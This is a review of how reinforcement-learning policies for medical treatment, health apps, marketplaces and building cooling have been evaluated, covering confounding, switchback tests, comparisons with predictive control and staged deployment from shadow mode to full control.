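The best-known attempt to learn how to treat sepsis from patient records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They trained it on 80 per cent of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital. The records covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, divided into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 values, including vital signs, laboratory results and drugs given. A clustering program then grouped steps with similar values, and each group became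 one state.

Each action combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 possible treatments. The reward was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not, so the return could range from −100 to +100. The team estimated from the records how patients moved between states under each treatment, then calculated the policy with the highest expected return.

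Different clusterings lead to different policies, so the team built 500 versions. They used weighted importance sampling on the remaining 20 per cent of the records to choose the version with the highest lower confidence bound. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from a separate database covering 128 hospitals. Its estimated return there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' own decisions. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

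### Objections to the AI Clinician

The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the policy's is weak evidence for the policy. Doctors gave no vasopressor 83 per cent of the time, and the policy would have given none 70 per cent of the time, so they must have agreed on giving none at least 53 per cent of the time. Vasopressor doses matched 58 per cent of the time overall, so nearly all the agreement came from periods when the patient did not seem to need the drug. Such patients are more likely to survive anyway.

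The estimated return is also hard to believe. Ignoring discounting, a rise from 56.9 to 84.5 would mean that better dosing cut mortality by almost two-thirds, from about 22 to 8 per cent. Weighted importance sampling is unreliable when some treatments are rare, and Rhee cites work by Nambiar and colleagues in which the most common treatments outnumbered the rarest by up to 6,400 to 1. The best of 500 versions may also owe its score partly to luck, but testing on a separate database protects against that problem.

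Jeter and colleagues, in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), examined the treatments the AI Clinician recommended for individual patients. A policy with a high average score can still recommend a dangerous dose for some patients. The AI Clinician's developers replied with more details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). In their original paper, they had already called for clinical trials and acknowledged that the policy used some laboratory results before doctors would have had them.

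Komorowski also co-wrote the 2019 guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare that Gottesman led. According to Rhee, Gottesman and colleagues identified seven pitfalls in evaluating learned policies, including choosing an unsuitable estimator and doing too little to check for confounding, in which some factor influences both the treatment and the outcome.

Zhiyao Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, re-examined learned sepsis policies using several rewards and estimators. The comparison included supervised learning and deliberately naive policies, such as choosing doses at random. Naive policies help check the estimator, since its scores mean little if random dosing scores well. Luo recommends reporting results separately for different groups of patients to find those a learned policy might help most.

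*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied how clinicians respond to recommendations from a model based on the AI Clinician. It cites an estimate that such models could cut sepsis mortality from around 13 to 5 per cent, but notes that recommendations make a difference only if doctors act on them. A policy that looks good before it is used may change few decisions, or the wrong ones, so a trial would have to compare doctors who receive the advice with doctors who do not.

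### A stroke policy whose benefit disappeared

Rhee's August 2026 study shows how an evaluation that follows common practice can find a benefit that probably does not exist. It used records of 44,894 patients from 20 South Korean hospitals who had had a stroke caused by a blocked artery. The policy chose among six options for preventing further clots, such as two antiplatelet drugs together or an anticoagulant with a statin, once during the acute phase and again at discharge. An action mask blocked the roughly 6 per cent of choices that broke clinical guidelines.

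The reward depended mainly on the patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee designed 14 versions of the reward and trained policies with five families of algorithms, including conservative, batch-constrained and implicit Q-learning. None of the five reliably beat the doctors in an initial comparison using a common reward. Rhee then used conservative Q-learning to compare rewards, and used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate each policy's gain over the doctors.

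| Reward | Estimated gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, adjusted for baseline severity | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early deterioration, both adjusted | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, adjusted | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

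The gain of +0.0101 was confounded by stroke severity, which the hospitals had recorded. Severity affected the reward directly, because patients with worse strokes end up more disabled whatever the treatment. Rhee calls this reward-embedded confounding. The gain had also passed a common test for confounding, the E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain a result away. An E-value of 1 means that no such factor is needed. The E-value here was about 18.37, which made the result look very safe.

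Suppose drugs A and B work equally well. On a recovery score from 0 to 1, patients with mild strokes average 0.9 and patients with severe strokes average 0.5, whichever drug they take. Doctors usually give drug B to the severe cases.

| | Mild strokes | Severe strokes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80 patients | 20 patients | 0.82 |
| Drug B | 20 patients | 80 patients | 0.58 |

The average score for all 200 patients is 0.70. A model that does not distinguish mild from severe strokes would predict an average of 0.82 if everyone took drug A, a false gain of 0.12. Subtracting the expected score for each patient's severity, 0.9 or 0.5, removes this gain because the average for both drugs is then zero.

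A model that separated the two groups perfectly would avoid this mistake even with the original scores, because it would compare the drugs only among similar patients. Real value functions separate the groups less well, and Rhee's had to separate them using 421 measurements per patient.

To adjust the reward, Rhee trained another model to predict each patient's disability from information recorded before treatment. The reward then became

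r = −(actual disability − predicted disability) / 6

A patient predicted to score 4 who ends up at 3 earns 1/6, or about 0.17, as does a patient predicted to score 2 who ends up at 1. The predictions explained about 70 per cent of the variation in disability, which shows how much of the original reward depended on the patient's condition on arrival.

Even the unadjusted gains were tiny. One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so +0.0101 is 6 per cent of a point, and Rhee takes a full point as the smallest difference that matters to patients. The estimates were also unstable, since adjusting the final outcome but not the penalty for early deterioration turned the gain of 0.0101 into a loss of 0.0065.

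The study has several limits. The adjustment may have removed up to 27 per cent of any real benefit, though allowing for this raises the gain only to about 0.0045. Rhee tested the adjusted rewards with one setting of one algorithm. Over 98 per cent of the measurements hardly changed between the two decisions, so reinforcement learning had little sequential structure to exploit. The hospitals also followed treatment guidelines closely, which left little to improve. A learned policy might do more where treatment varies more widely, or for other decisions such as when to give clot-dissolving drugs.

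Rhee applied a checklist based on these findings to three highly cited treatment studies, including the AI Clinician. None of the three reported fitted Q-evaluation or adjusted its reward for the patients' expected outcome. Their gains may still be real, but it is unclear how much of each came from the severity of the patients' illness.

### When to start vasopressin

A study of septic shock, the form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, provides stronger support for learned policies. Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add a second, vasopressin. Guidelines suggest adding it when the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, describes the best timing as uncertain.

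In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to learn a rule for deciding each hour, for up to five days, whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. The team then applied the rule to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

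| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that time | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score at that time (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |

When doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19 per cent lower, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simple rules, including starting vasopressin once lactate passed a fixed level, were associated with worse survival than the doctors' decisions.

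The team also looked for associations that should not exist, since finding one would have pointed to a flaw in the analysis. For example, agreement with the rule should not affect whether a patient dies in an odd or an even hour, and they found no significant association.

However, the E-value was only 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor that raised both the chance of following the rule and the chance of death by 46 per cent could explain the whole result. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors controlled it, and both could affect treatment and survival.

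The result also depended on how the team set up the learning problem. It lost statistical significance when they used two-hour time steps or weighted every part of the reward equally. Reducing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 weakened the association, giving an odds ratio of 0.91 (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.11).

Another reason for doubt is that the vasopressin study found a larger benefit than randomised trials did. According to *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The guide treats this difference as a reason for caution, though it accepts that better timing might make the drug more effective. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care specialist, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that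 the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

A related randomised trial, VASSPR, compares starting vasopressin at a total vasopressor dose equivalent to 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine with starting it at 0.4 micrograms (*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*). Each hospital uses one threshold for a period and then the other. If the lower threshold saved lives, this would support the learned rule's general preference for starting earlier, but the trial would not test whether the rule can choose the right moment for each patient.

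### Diuretics at the University of Michigan

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more cautious policy for deciding each day whether to give a patient a loop diuretic, a drug that reduces fluid in the lungs by making the kidneys excrete more water. The study used records of 36,570 hospital stays by patients who needed extra oxygen. The team trained the policy on stays from 2015 to 2018 and evaluated it on 6,805 stays from 2019.

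The policy sorts patients into 60 states. In 36 of them, the choice made little difference to the estimated outcome, so the policy leaves the decision to the doctor. In 22 others, it recommends what most doctors already did. It differs from the majority practice in only two states, where it always recommends a diuretic and doctors gave one about a third of the time.

Leaving most decisions to doctors also makes the policy easier to evaluate, because more of the records match it. The effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half the number of stays in the test. When the researchers removed this feature, no policy reached an effective sample size of 10 per cent, and they could not estimate the benefit reliably.

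The policy reduced estimated mortality in the test year from 6.2 to 5.7 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction was −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, which just includes zero. Among the 2,152 stays that included either of the two disputed states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8 to 2.2 per cent, and the interval for that reduction was 0.4 to 2.8 points.

Taken at face value, these figures mean about 35 fewer deaths across all stays, including about 34 in stays that included a disputed state. Almost all the benefit therefore depends on whether doctors were wrong to withhold diuretics from those patients. The patients were slightly older than average and had mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues suggest may explain the doctors' reluctance. They also had signs of excess fluid, so a diuretic might still have helped. If the doctors had other good but unrecorded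 reasons, the estimated benefit could be false.

### Do these policies work in other hospitals?

The Michigan policy has no external validation, since the 2019 test used the same hospital. The vasopressin study used three external databases, and the association with lower mortality was consistent across them. The hospitals used vasopressin quite differently. In Pittsburgh, doctors started it at a typical norepinephrine dose of 0.6, compared with 0.14 at the Californian hospitals whose data were used to develop the rule.

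External validation on past records guards against a policy that fits only one hospital, but not against a bias that hospitals share. If doctors everywhere delay vasopressin in certain patients for the same unrecorded reason, every database will be misleading in the same direction. The test also leaves out practical differences, such as how quickly laboratory results arrive and whether doctors follow the advice.

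Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained a steroid-dosing policy on 3,070 patients from one American database. They then applied it unchanged to 372 patients from another, whose organ failure was more severe at the start. The policy used steroids less often than the doctors did, and its estimated return was higher in both databases (1.94 against 1.84 in the first, 1.82 against 1.71 in the second).

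These estimates do not fit the reward in the paper, which was +1 for survival and −1 for death. In the original database 38.6 per cent of patients died, so the doctors' average return from this reward was about 0.23. A version with small bonuses for daily improvement could add at most about 1.05 over a week, which would raise the doctors' average to only about 1.3 even if every patient earned every bonus. Unless the published figures use a different scale, the estimator was wrong by far more than the difference it was supposed to measure, and repeating the estimate in another database does not correct such an error.

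### Has a learned policy treated patients in hospital?

No randomised trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to guide hospital treatment, though a small or very recent one could have been missed. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the evidence on using AI to tailor fluid treatment still came from past records and could only suggest hypotheses.

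*The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* describes a model that chooses treatments for a stomach infection, and states that doctors should not yet use the model to make decisions. The vasopressin researchers plan to introduce their model in clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

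One obstacle to a trial is the number of patients it would need. If the Michigan policy really reduces mortality from 6.2 to 5.7 per cent, a trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the trial enrolled only patients in the two disputed states, and the estimated fall from 3.8 to 2.2 per cent were real, about 1,800 in each group would be enough. Past records may be most useful for finding disagreements like this that are worth testing in a trial.

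Insulin dosing should be easier to test, because blood sugar responds within hours and is simple to measure. Luo trained insulin policies on intensive-care records and estimated that the policies performed about as well as clinicians, but no patient received the recommended doses. In 2024, Jafar and colleagues reported both simulated and clinical results for a learned adviser for people with diabetes who inject insulin several times a day. The system helps people manage a long-term condition, so its results are weak evidence about treating critically ill patients.

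### Toothbrushing prompts

Learned policies have reached patients more often through phone apps than in hospitals. Trials have used them to send messages encouraging people to exercise, lose weight, take their medication regularly and quit smoking. Researchers can safely randomise these messages, which avoids the bias that unrecorded factors can cause in studies of hospital records.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. The registered trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024, with 79 participants from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each received an electric toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days. Twice a day, before the participant's usual brushing time, the algorithm decided whether to send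 a prompt.

Oralytics uses a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that chooses each action only for its immediate reward. Because people may start to ignore frequent prompts, the team adjusted the reward to include an estimate of each prompt's effect on later brushing.

The algorithm estimates the advantage of a prompt, which is the expected reward with it minus the expected reward without it. This is a weighted sum, f(s) · β, where f(s) contains the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts, whether the participant opened the app the day before, and a constant. The weights β are uncertain, so the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over their possible values. It sends a prompt with probability

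π = E[ρ(f(s) · β)]

where ρ is an S-shaped function that rises with the advantage, and E is the average over the distribution of β. The algorithm therefore sends prompts often where they probably help and seldom where they probably do not. Some randomness remains in between, so it continues to learn.

Every Sunday, the algorithm updated the weights using data from all participants. Each person provided data on only 140 decisions, too few to learn a reliable policy for that person alone. In later simulations based on the trial data, pooling participants' data gave an average brushing score of 69.7, only slightly higher than the 69.4 from learning a separate policy for each person.

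The trial also tested the fallbacks. Each morning, the software prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, so that a phone could use the last schedule it received if the connection failed. This helped on four days when the learning service went down, affecting 23 or 24 participants each time. When the software could not read its own database, it decided at random whether to send each prompt, with a probability of one half. The team still had to exclude seven participants because the system had saved their data incorrectly.

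To test whether the algorithm had learned anything, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times for each of 16 situations, assuming that prompts had no effect in that situation, and compared the real algorithm's estimates with the simulated ones. Evening prompts seemed to help people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before, and the estimates for them stood out from the simulations. Morning prompts seemed not to help people who already brushed well and used the app. In another situation, the algorithm appeared to have learned that prompts worked, but the simulations often produced the same pattern by chance.

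These results show that the algorithm learned when to send some of its prompts, but not how much the app improved brushing, which is left to the trial's separate main analysis. The team planned to start a second phase, a randomised controlled trial, in spring 2025.

### Do learned prompts beat random ones?

HeartSteps, an earlier app, used reinforcement learning to encourage physical activity. Liao and colleagues designed its algorithm, and Oralytics uses the same kind of linear reward model. HeartSteps helped show that such a system could work, but early trials in this field typically had only tens or hundreds of participants, and many paid them to take part.

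A much larger trial could separate the effect of learning from the effect of receiving messages. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 American users of Fitbit activity trackers who walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day, and did not pay them. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups for 60 days. One group received no study messages. The other three received one message a day, chosen at random in one group, by fixed rules based on a questionnaire in another, and by a learned policy in the third. All three methods used the same library of messages, with six themes and a choice of morning or afternoon delivery.

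After one month, relative to starting levels, the group with the learned policy walked 296 more steps a day than the group without messages, 218 more than the random group and 238 more than the fixed-rule group. The main planned comparison was at two months, when the advantage over no messages had fallen to 210 steps and the learned policy was no longer significantly better than random messages or fixed rules.

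The main analysis included only 7,711 of the people enrolled, 86 per cent of them women, and the researchers registered the trial retrospectively. The paper is also inconsistent about how often the learned policy explored. If the policy chose 70 to 80 per cent of its messages at random, it would have been hard to distinguish from the random group. If it followed its own recommendations that often instead, the weak result at two months is more disappointing.

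The random group makes this trial informative. If the researchers had compared the learned policy only with a no-message group, they would have found a gain of 210 steps a day and could easily have credited all of it to the policy.

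## Does it beat the methods already in use?

The Fitbit trial could assign people to groups at random because a message to one person hardly affects how far another walks. In many operations, though, the treated and untreated groups affect each other, so a simple randomised comparison can be badly wrong.

### When a randomised test fails

A randomised test can overstate a new method's benefit when the old and new methods share resources. Suppose a ride-hailing company splits 200 passengers at random between an old and a new system for matching them with drivers, and both systems use the same 150 drivers. Either system on its own would complete 150 trips. If the new one assigns drivers faster, it might complete 90 trips for its 100 passengers and leave drivers for only 60 of the others. The test would show a gain of 50 per cent, although switching everyone to the new system would not increase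 the total number of trips. The same bias can arise when two ordering policies share a warehouse's stock, or when two cooling controllers run neighbouring parts of an open-plan office and share its air.

Competition also reduced the gains from a learned bidding policy in Alibaba's advertising auctions. Rawat reports that the policy, which ignored other bidders, raised purchases per unit of cost by 35 per cent for ten advertisers with no keywords in common, but by only 6 per cent across a thousand competing advertisers.

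### Switchback tests and carry-over

A switchback test avoids this problem by giving the whole city or building to one controller at a time. But *Determining the best way to route drivers for ridesharing via reinforcement learning* (King, 2022) explains that each match between a driver and a rider changes where drivers will be later. The policy used in one period therefore affects results in the next, which is called carry-over.

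Suppose drivers earn 100 an hour under the old matcher and 110 under the new one, once each matcher has had time to reposition them. The company switches between the two every three hours, and drivers take an hour to reach their new positions after each switch.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New matcher | 100 | 110 | 110 | 106.7 |
| Old matcher | 110 | 100 | 100 | 103.3 |

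The new matcher starts with drivers badly placed by the old one and leaves well-placed drivers for the old one, so with three-hour periods the measured gain is 3.3, a third of the true gain of 10. Discarding the first hour of each period gives the correct gain but loses a third of the data. With 12-hour periods and nothing discarded, the measured gain would be 8.3, but two weeks contain only 28 of these periods, compared with 112 three-hour periods.

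The number of periods matters because a switchback test can produce many observations from few independent assignments, as *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out. In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, Hu and Wager (2022) calculated how carry-over affects the length of test needed when the influence of past conditions fades at a steady rate. In a standard design, halving the error takes a test eight times as long. Discarding suitable observations reduces this to a little over four times as long, close to what it would take without carry-over. A team that doesn't know how long carry-over lasts can find out with a series of switchback tests, using a method from *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020).

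Carry-over can also make a new controller appear to save energy when it doesn't. Suppose a building needs 100 units of cooling energy a day under either controller, but the new one lets the walls warm up and uses only 90 units on its first day. The old controller then needs 110 the next day to remove the stored heat. The new controller appears to save 18 per cent, although running it every day would save nothing. Discarding the first two hours of each day corrects this only if both the warming and the extra cooling happen within those hours.

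The chiller trial reduced this risk by comparing hours with similar cooling load, since stored heat shows up as extra load. It also compared hours with similar outdoor temperature, because three months of daily alternation gives each controller only about 45 days, and one could easily get more of the hot days. Having about 26,000 five-minute readings would not correct such an imbalance.

Companies can sometimes stop a test early, but checking the results every day increases the chance of a false positive. Shi and colleagues, whose work King describes, therefore spread the permitted error rate over the planned checks. In ride-hailing data, they found a significant difference on day 12 of a planned 14. Switchback tests are unsuitable where carry-over is large, switching is expensive or the system changes quickly, according to *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations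 in Switchback Experiments* (2024).

### Comparing with places that did not change

Tmall could not legally charge different customers different prices at the same time, which ruled out an ordinary randomised test of its learned pricing policy. It instead used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in the treated one. If revenue per visitor rises by 12 for products with learned prices and by 8 for similar products priced by staff, the estimated effect is 4. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the learned prices. Tmall checked this on two groups of products under the same pricing policy, which scored 1.00 and 0.99 on its growth measure.

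Synthetic control builds the comparison from a weighted mix of untreated places. Suppose a pilot hotel's past revenue closely followed 60 per cent of hotel A's plus 40 per cent of hotel B's. If A now earns 200 and B earns 250, the method predicts that the pilot hotel would have earned 220 without the pilot, so actual revenue of 242 suggests a gain of 10 per cent.

China Lodging Group used synthetic control in 2015 to test a learned discount policy at five hotels in Shanghai, with 271 others available for comparison. Rawat reports that revenue per available room rose by 11.8 per cent. Synthetic control cannot separate the policy's effect from that of anything else that affected only the pilot hotels, such as extra attention from managers. DiDi's estimate of 5.3 per cent for a whole city combined synthetic control with difference-in-differences.

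### The case for learning and the case against

In buildings, the main alternative to reinforcement learning is model predictive control. It uses a model of the building to plan several hours ahead, carries out the first action, then plans again from new measurements. Advocates of reinforcement learning want to avoid the work of building and validating that model for each site and keeping it accurate. They also argue that a learned policy can capture delayed effects that fixed rules miss. For example, Facebook's earlier system for sending notifications could not account for benefits that arrived long after a message.

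Sceptics can reply that most learned building controllers train in a simulator, and that creating a simulator for each site brings back the engineering work that learning was supposed to remove. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, although they favour further work on learning. The limits in a predictive controller are also explicit, which makes them easier to check, though they hold only if the model and forecasts are accurate. In Rawat's own simulations, exact planning generally did at least as well as reinforcement learning on problems small enough to solve exactly.

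A team can check in advance whether there are delayed effects to learn. Facebook's software fits a model to past records and tests whether anything in the current state helps predict the next state. If nothing does, reinforcement learning has no advantage over scoring each decision separately.

### Classic inventory problems

Gijsbrechts and colleagues (2022) tested deep reinforcement learning on three standard inventory problems, all in simulation. In one, customers who find a product sold out buy elsewhere. In another, the firm can order from a cheap, slow supplier or a fast, expensive one. In the third, warehouses at several levels supply each other. Rawat reports that the learned policies matched strong ordering rules on some problems, but only after a lot of tuning, and that specialised policies often beat the learned ones.

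Combining reinforcement learning with conventional planning rules reduces the tuning needed. In offline tests for DeepStock, one standard learning algorithm needed 32 attempts to find training settings that beat Amazon's training method. It needed only seven when the network set a stock target, as conventional planners do. The practical choice may therefore be how much of the conventional rule to keep.

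### A simulated chilled-water plant

Zhang, Lin and Yang (2025), in *Optimal Control of a Data Center Chilled Water Plant with Deep Q-Network*, compared a learned controller with a predictive one on a simulated data-centre cooling plant. Both controllers set the speed of the cooling-water pumps and tower fans every hour for one month. The learned controller saved 15.4 per cent of the energy, slightly less than the 15.9 per cent saved by the predictive controller.

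Both figures are relative to a baseline that ran the pumps and fans at a constant 50 hertz, the top of the permitted range. Their power use falls steeply as they slow down, so a lower fixed speed might have achieved part of the saving without either method.

The comparison also barely tests long-run planning. The learned controller's discount factor was 0.01, so energy used an hour later counted 1 per cent as much as energy used now. In effect, it learned which speeds were most efficient for the current weather and load. It reached 15.4 per cent after replaying the same month 119 times, and the researchers describe no test on a different month.

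The paper suggests that the method could suit plants with few past records. The 13.1 per cent saving on the first pass is encouraging, and the result shows that learning can come close to predictive control on a simple task. But the simulator was built from a real plant's records, so the result does not show that learning removes the need for data.

### Comparisons in houses

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compared two learning algorithms with predictive control in a detailed simulation of a heat pump in a Brussels house. Under the heaviest discomfort penalty in the main comparison, the learned controllers used 1 to 2 per cent less energy than predictive control but broke the temperature limits about twice as much.

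The way the comfort limits were expressed mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Treating them as a strict requirement instead of a penalty raised energy use by 7 per cent for predictive control and about 30 per cent for the learners. Depending on this choice, the same kind of learner could use about 15 per cent less energy than a conventional controller or over 10 per cent more. Either way, it kept the house much closer to the required temperatures than the conventional controller did.

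The predictive controller usually did better in cold weather, but one of the learners did better in the mildest test period. The predictive controller had the advantage of exact forecasts of the heat given off by people and appliances, which the learners did not receive. The learners took 22 microseconds per decision and the predictive controller took about four seconds, but both are fast enough for a decision every 15 minutes.

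Earlier comparisons of learned and predictive controllers have had conflicting results. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a year-long simulation in which a learned controller saved 7.1 per cent and three predictive controllers saved 7.2 to 8.4 per cent. In a study of systems that supply several forms of energy, learning beat a simple predictive controller when forecasts were imperfect. There appears to be no live head-to-head test on power grids.

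Mulayim and colleagues compared predictive control with a learned controller in an occupied house in Indiana, where each adjusted a heat pump's thermostat for about a month. After adjustment for outdoor temperature, predictive control saved 18.1 per cent relative to the ordinary thermostat schedule, and the learned controller saved 20.9 per cent. The difference between the two methods was far from statistically significant. They ran in different winters, with 23 usable days each.

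Part of the learned controller's saving came from keeping the house colder. The indoor temperature averaged 18.3°C, compared with 19.1°C under predictive control and 19.9°C under the ordinary thermostat, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. After adjustment for indoor temperature as well, the learned controller saved 8.0 per cent and predictive control 11.3 per cent. This difference was not significant either.

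The researchers estimate that installing the learned controller in another house would take about six days of work, compared with nine for predictive control. But the learned controller still planned 24 hours ahead with a simple thermal model, whose values it learned from data. Those values were not always sensible, and by the end they implied that sunshine cooled the house. The trial is better evidence for fitting a model automatically than for doing without one.

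### Why do cooling studies report larger gains?

Marketplace gains over well-tuned incumbents are typically one or two per cent, while many cooling studies report 10 to 20 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the choice of baseline. If a simple rule uses 100 units of energy, a well-tuned rule 88 and a learned controller 84, the learned controller saves 16 per cent over the simple rule but only 4.5 per cent over the tuned one. DiDi's incumbent already used an optimiser to match drivers and passengers, whereas the simulated chilled-water plant ran its pumps at a fixed speed. In commerce, China Lodging Group achieved a larger gain of 11.8 per cent, and it may have had more room to improve because it had found conventional optimisation impractical.

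The percentages also refer to different totals. DiDi's gain of 1.3 per cent applies to all driver income, while a cooling study may count only one part of a building's energy use. Zhang, Lin and Yang put cooling and ventilation at 30 to 40 per cent of a data centre's energy use, so cutting that part by 10 per cent saves 3 to 4 per cent of the total.

Short tests make large published savings more likely. In the Indiana house, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the learned controller's saving ran from about 3 to 38 per cent. With an interval that wide, an estimate has to reach about 18 per cent to be statistically significant. If the true saving were 10 per cent, about one such test in five would reach that threshold, and every one of those would overstate the saving. Publishing mainly the significant results would therefore inflate the average published saving. Nobody knows how many disappointing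 cooling trials went unpublished. Meta's auction tests, by contrast, were large enough to detect a gain of 0.17 per cent.

The chiller trial saved less on hot days, so a test in mild weather may overstate the saving over a whole year. Trials that cover only part of a building can also overstate savings, according to the 2026 paper *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*. Heat moves between rooms, so a controller that cools one room less may benefit from the cooling next door.

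These biases probably don't explain the whole gap, because Luo and colleagues still found savings of 9 and 13 per cent against well-tuned rules. Cooling plants may have more to gain, because small reductions in fan and pump speed save a lot of power. A better matcher can place drivers more usefully, but the number of passengers limits how much it can gain.

### Language-model agents

Researchers have begun to test language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on the same control tasks. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 1,320 simulated ordering problems. The score was 0.494 when the model made every decision itself, and 0.501 when it only estimated demand and other unknowns for a conventional ordering method. The score was highest, at 0.538, when the model could accept or override the conventional method's recommendation. That was 21 per cent better than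 the conventional method alone, which implies that the method scored about 0.44.

These results favour combining a language model with an established method, but they do not include reinforcement learning. The benchmark in *gym-invmgmt* (2026) includes it among 29 conventional, learned and hybrid configurations. It also includes a language model, which chooses a strategy for the whole run while a fixed program places the orders.

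*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning and language models on a simulation of the liquid cooling for Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Standard industry rules kept the servers between 20 and 40°C 77 per cent of the time. The best learned policy kept them in that range 96 per cent of the time and used 13 per cent less power in the cooling towers. A learned policy that could not control the individual valves did worse than the rules, at 65 per cent.

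The team then trained language models to imitate the learned policy. These models outperformed both the original policy and language models given only a few examples in their prompts. Naug and colleagues think that imitation smoothed out the original policy's erratic decisions. If so, a simpler model trained the same way might bring some of the same benefit. The language models still depended on reinforcement learning, which supplied their training examples.

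The language models could explain their actions in words, which might help operators. But an expert who checked one explanation found that it covered the higher coolant temperature and not how the controller had divided the flow between three branches. The study did not include predictive control, so it does not show whether either kind of AI would beat a well-built predictive controller.

Neubauer and colleagues (2026), cited in *From Data to Valves*, reviewed 66 studies and found that language models were still at the research stage for controlling heating and cooling on their own. The review supported using them to interpret information and organise work around conventional controllers. The inventory and cooling tests used models that were small or have since been superseded, so the results may understate what current models can do.

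## How are live systems supervised, updated and regulated?

A live test usually lasts a few weeks or months, with the developers watching closely. In routine service, the developers move on, staff change and the equipment ages. Operators need to hand control to the policy gradually, notice when it stops working well, and be able to take control back.

### From shadow mode to full control

The first stage is shadow mode, in which the existing system still runs the operation and the policy's proposed actions are not carried out, as in the hotel project. This reveals missing inputs, slow responses and proposals that would break a limit, but it cannot show where the policy's actions would lead. Suppose a policy's proposed cooling is slightly too low, enough to warm a server room by 0.1°C per step. Each proposal looks harmless because the existing system holds the room at 24°C. If the policy were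 in control and never corrected the error, the room could reach 26°C in 20 steps.

At the next stage, the policy advises a person, as in the coal-fired power stations. Comparing the results of accepted and rejected advice can be misleading, because staff may accept advice mainly in easy cases. Some operations, such as emergency grid control, have to skip this stage because a person would not have time to decide.

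The policy can then take control within narrow bounds, such as setpoints within half a degree of those of the existing controller, or control only some of the machines, as in the trial by Zhan and colleagues.

| Stage | What to log | Reasons to stop or step back |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Inputs, both controllers' actions, response times, proposals that break a limit | Unexplained differences from the incumbent |
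| Advice | The above, plus whether staff followed the advice and why | Staff often reject it for good reasons, or accept it without checking |
| Narrow control | The above, plus predicted and actual results, margins to limits, and every intervention by a filter or fallback | A serious breach, a failed sensor or no permitted action |
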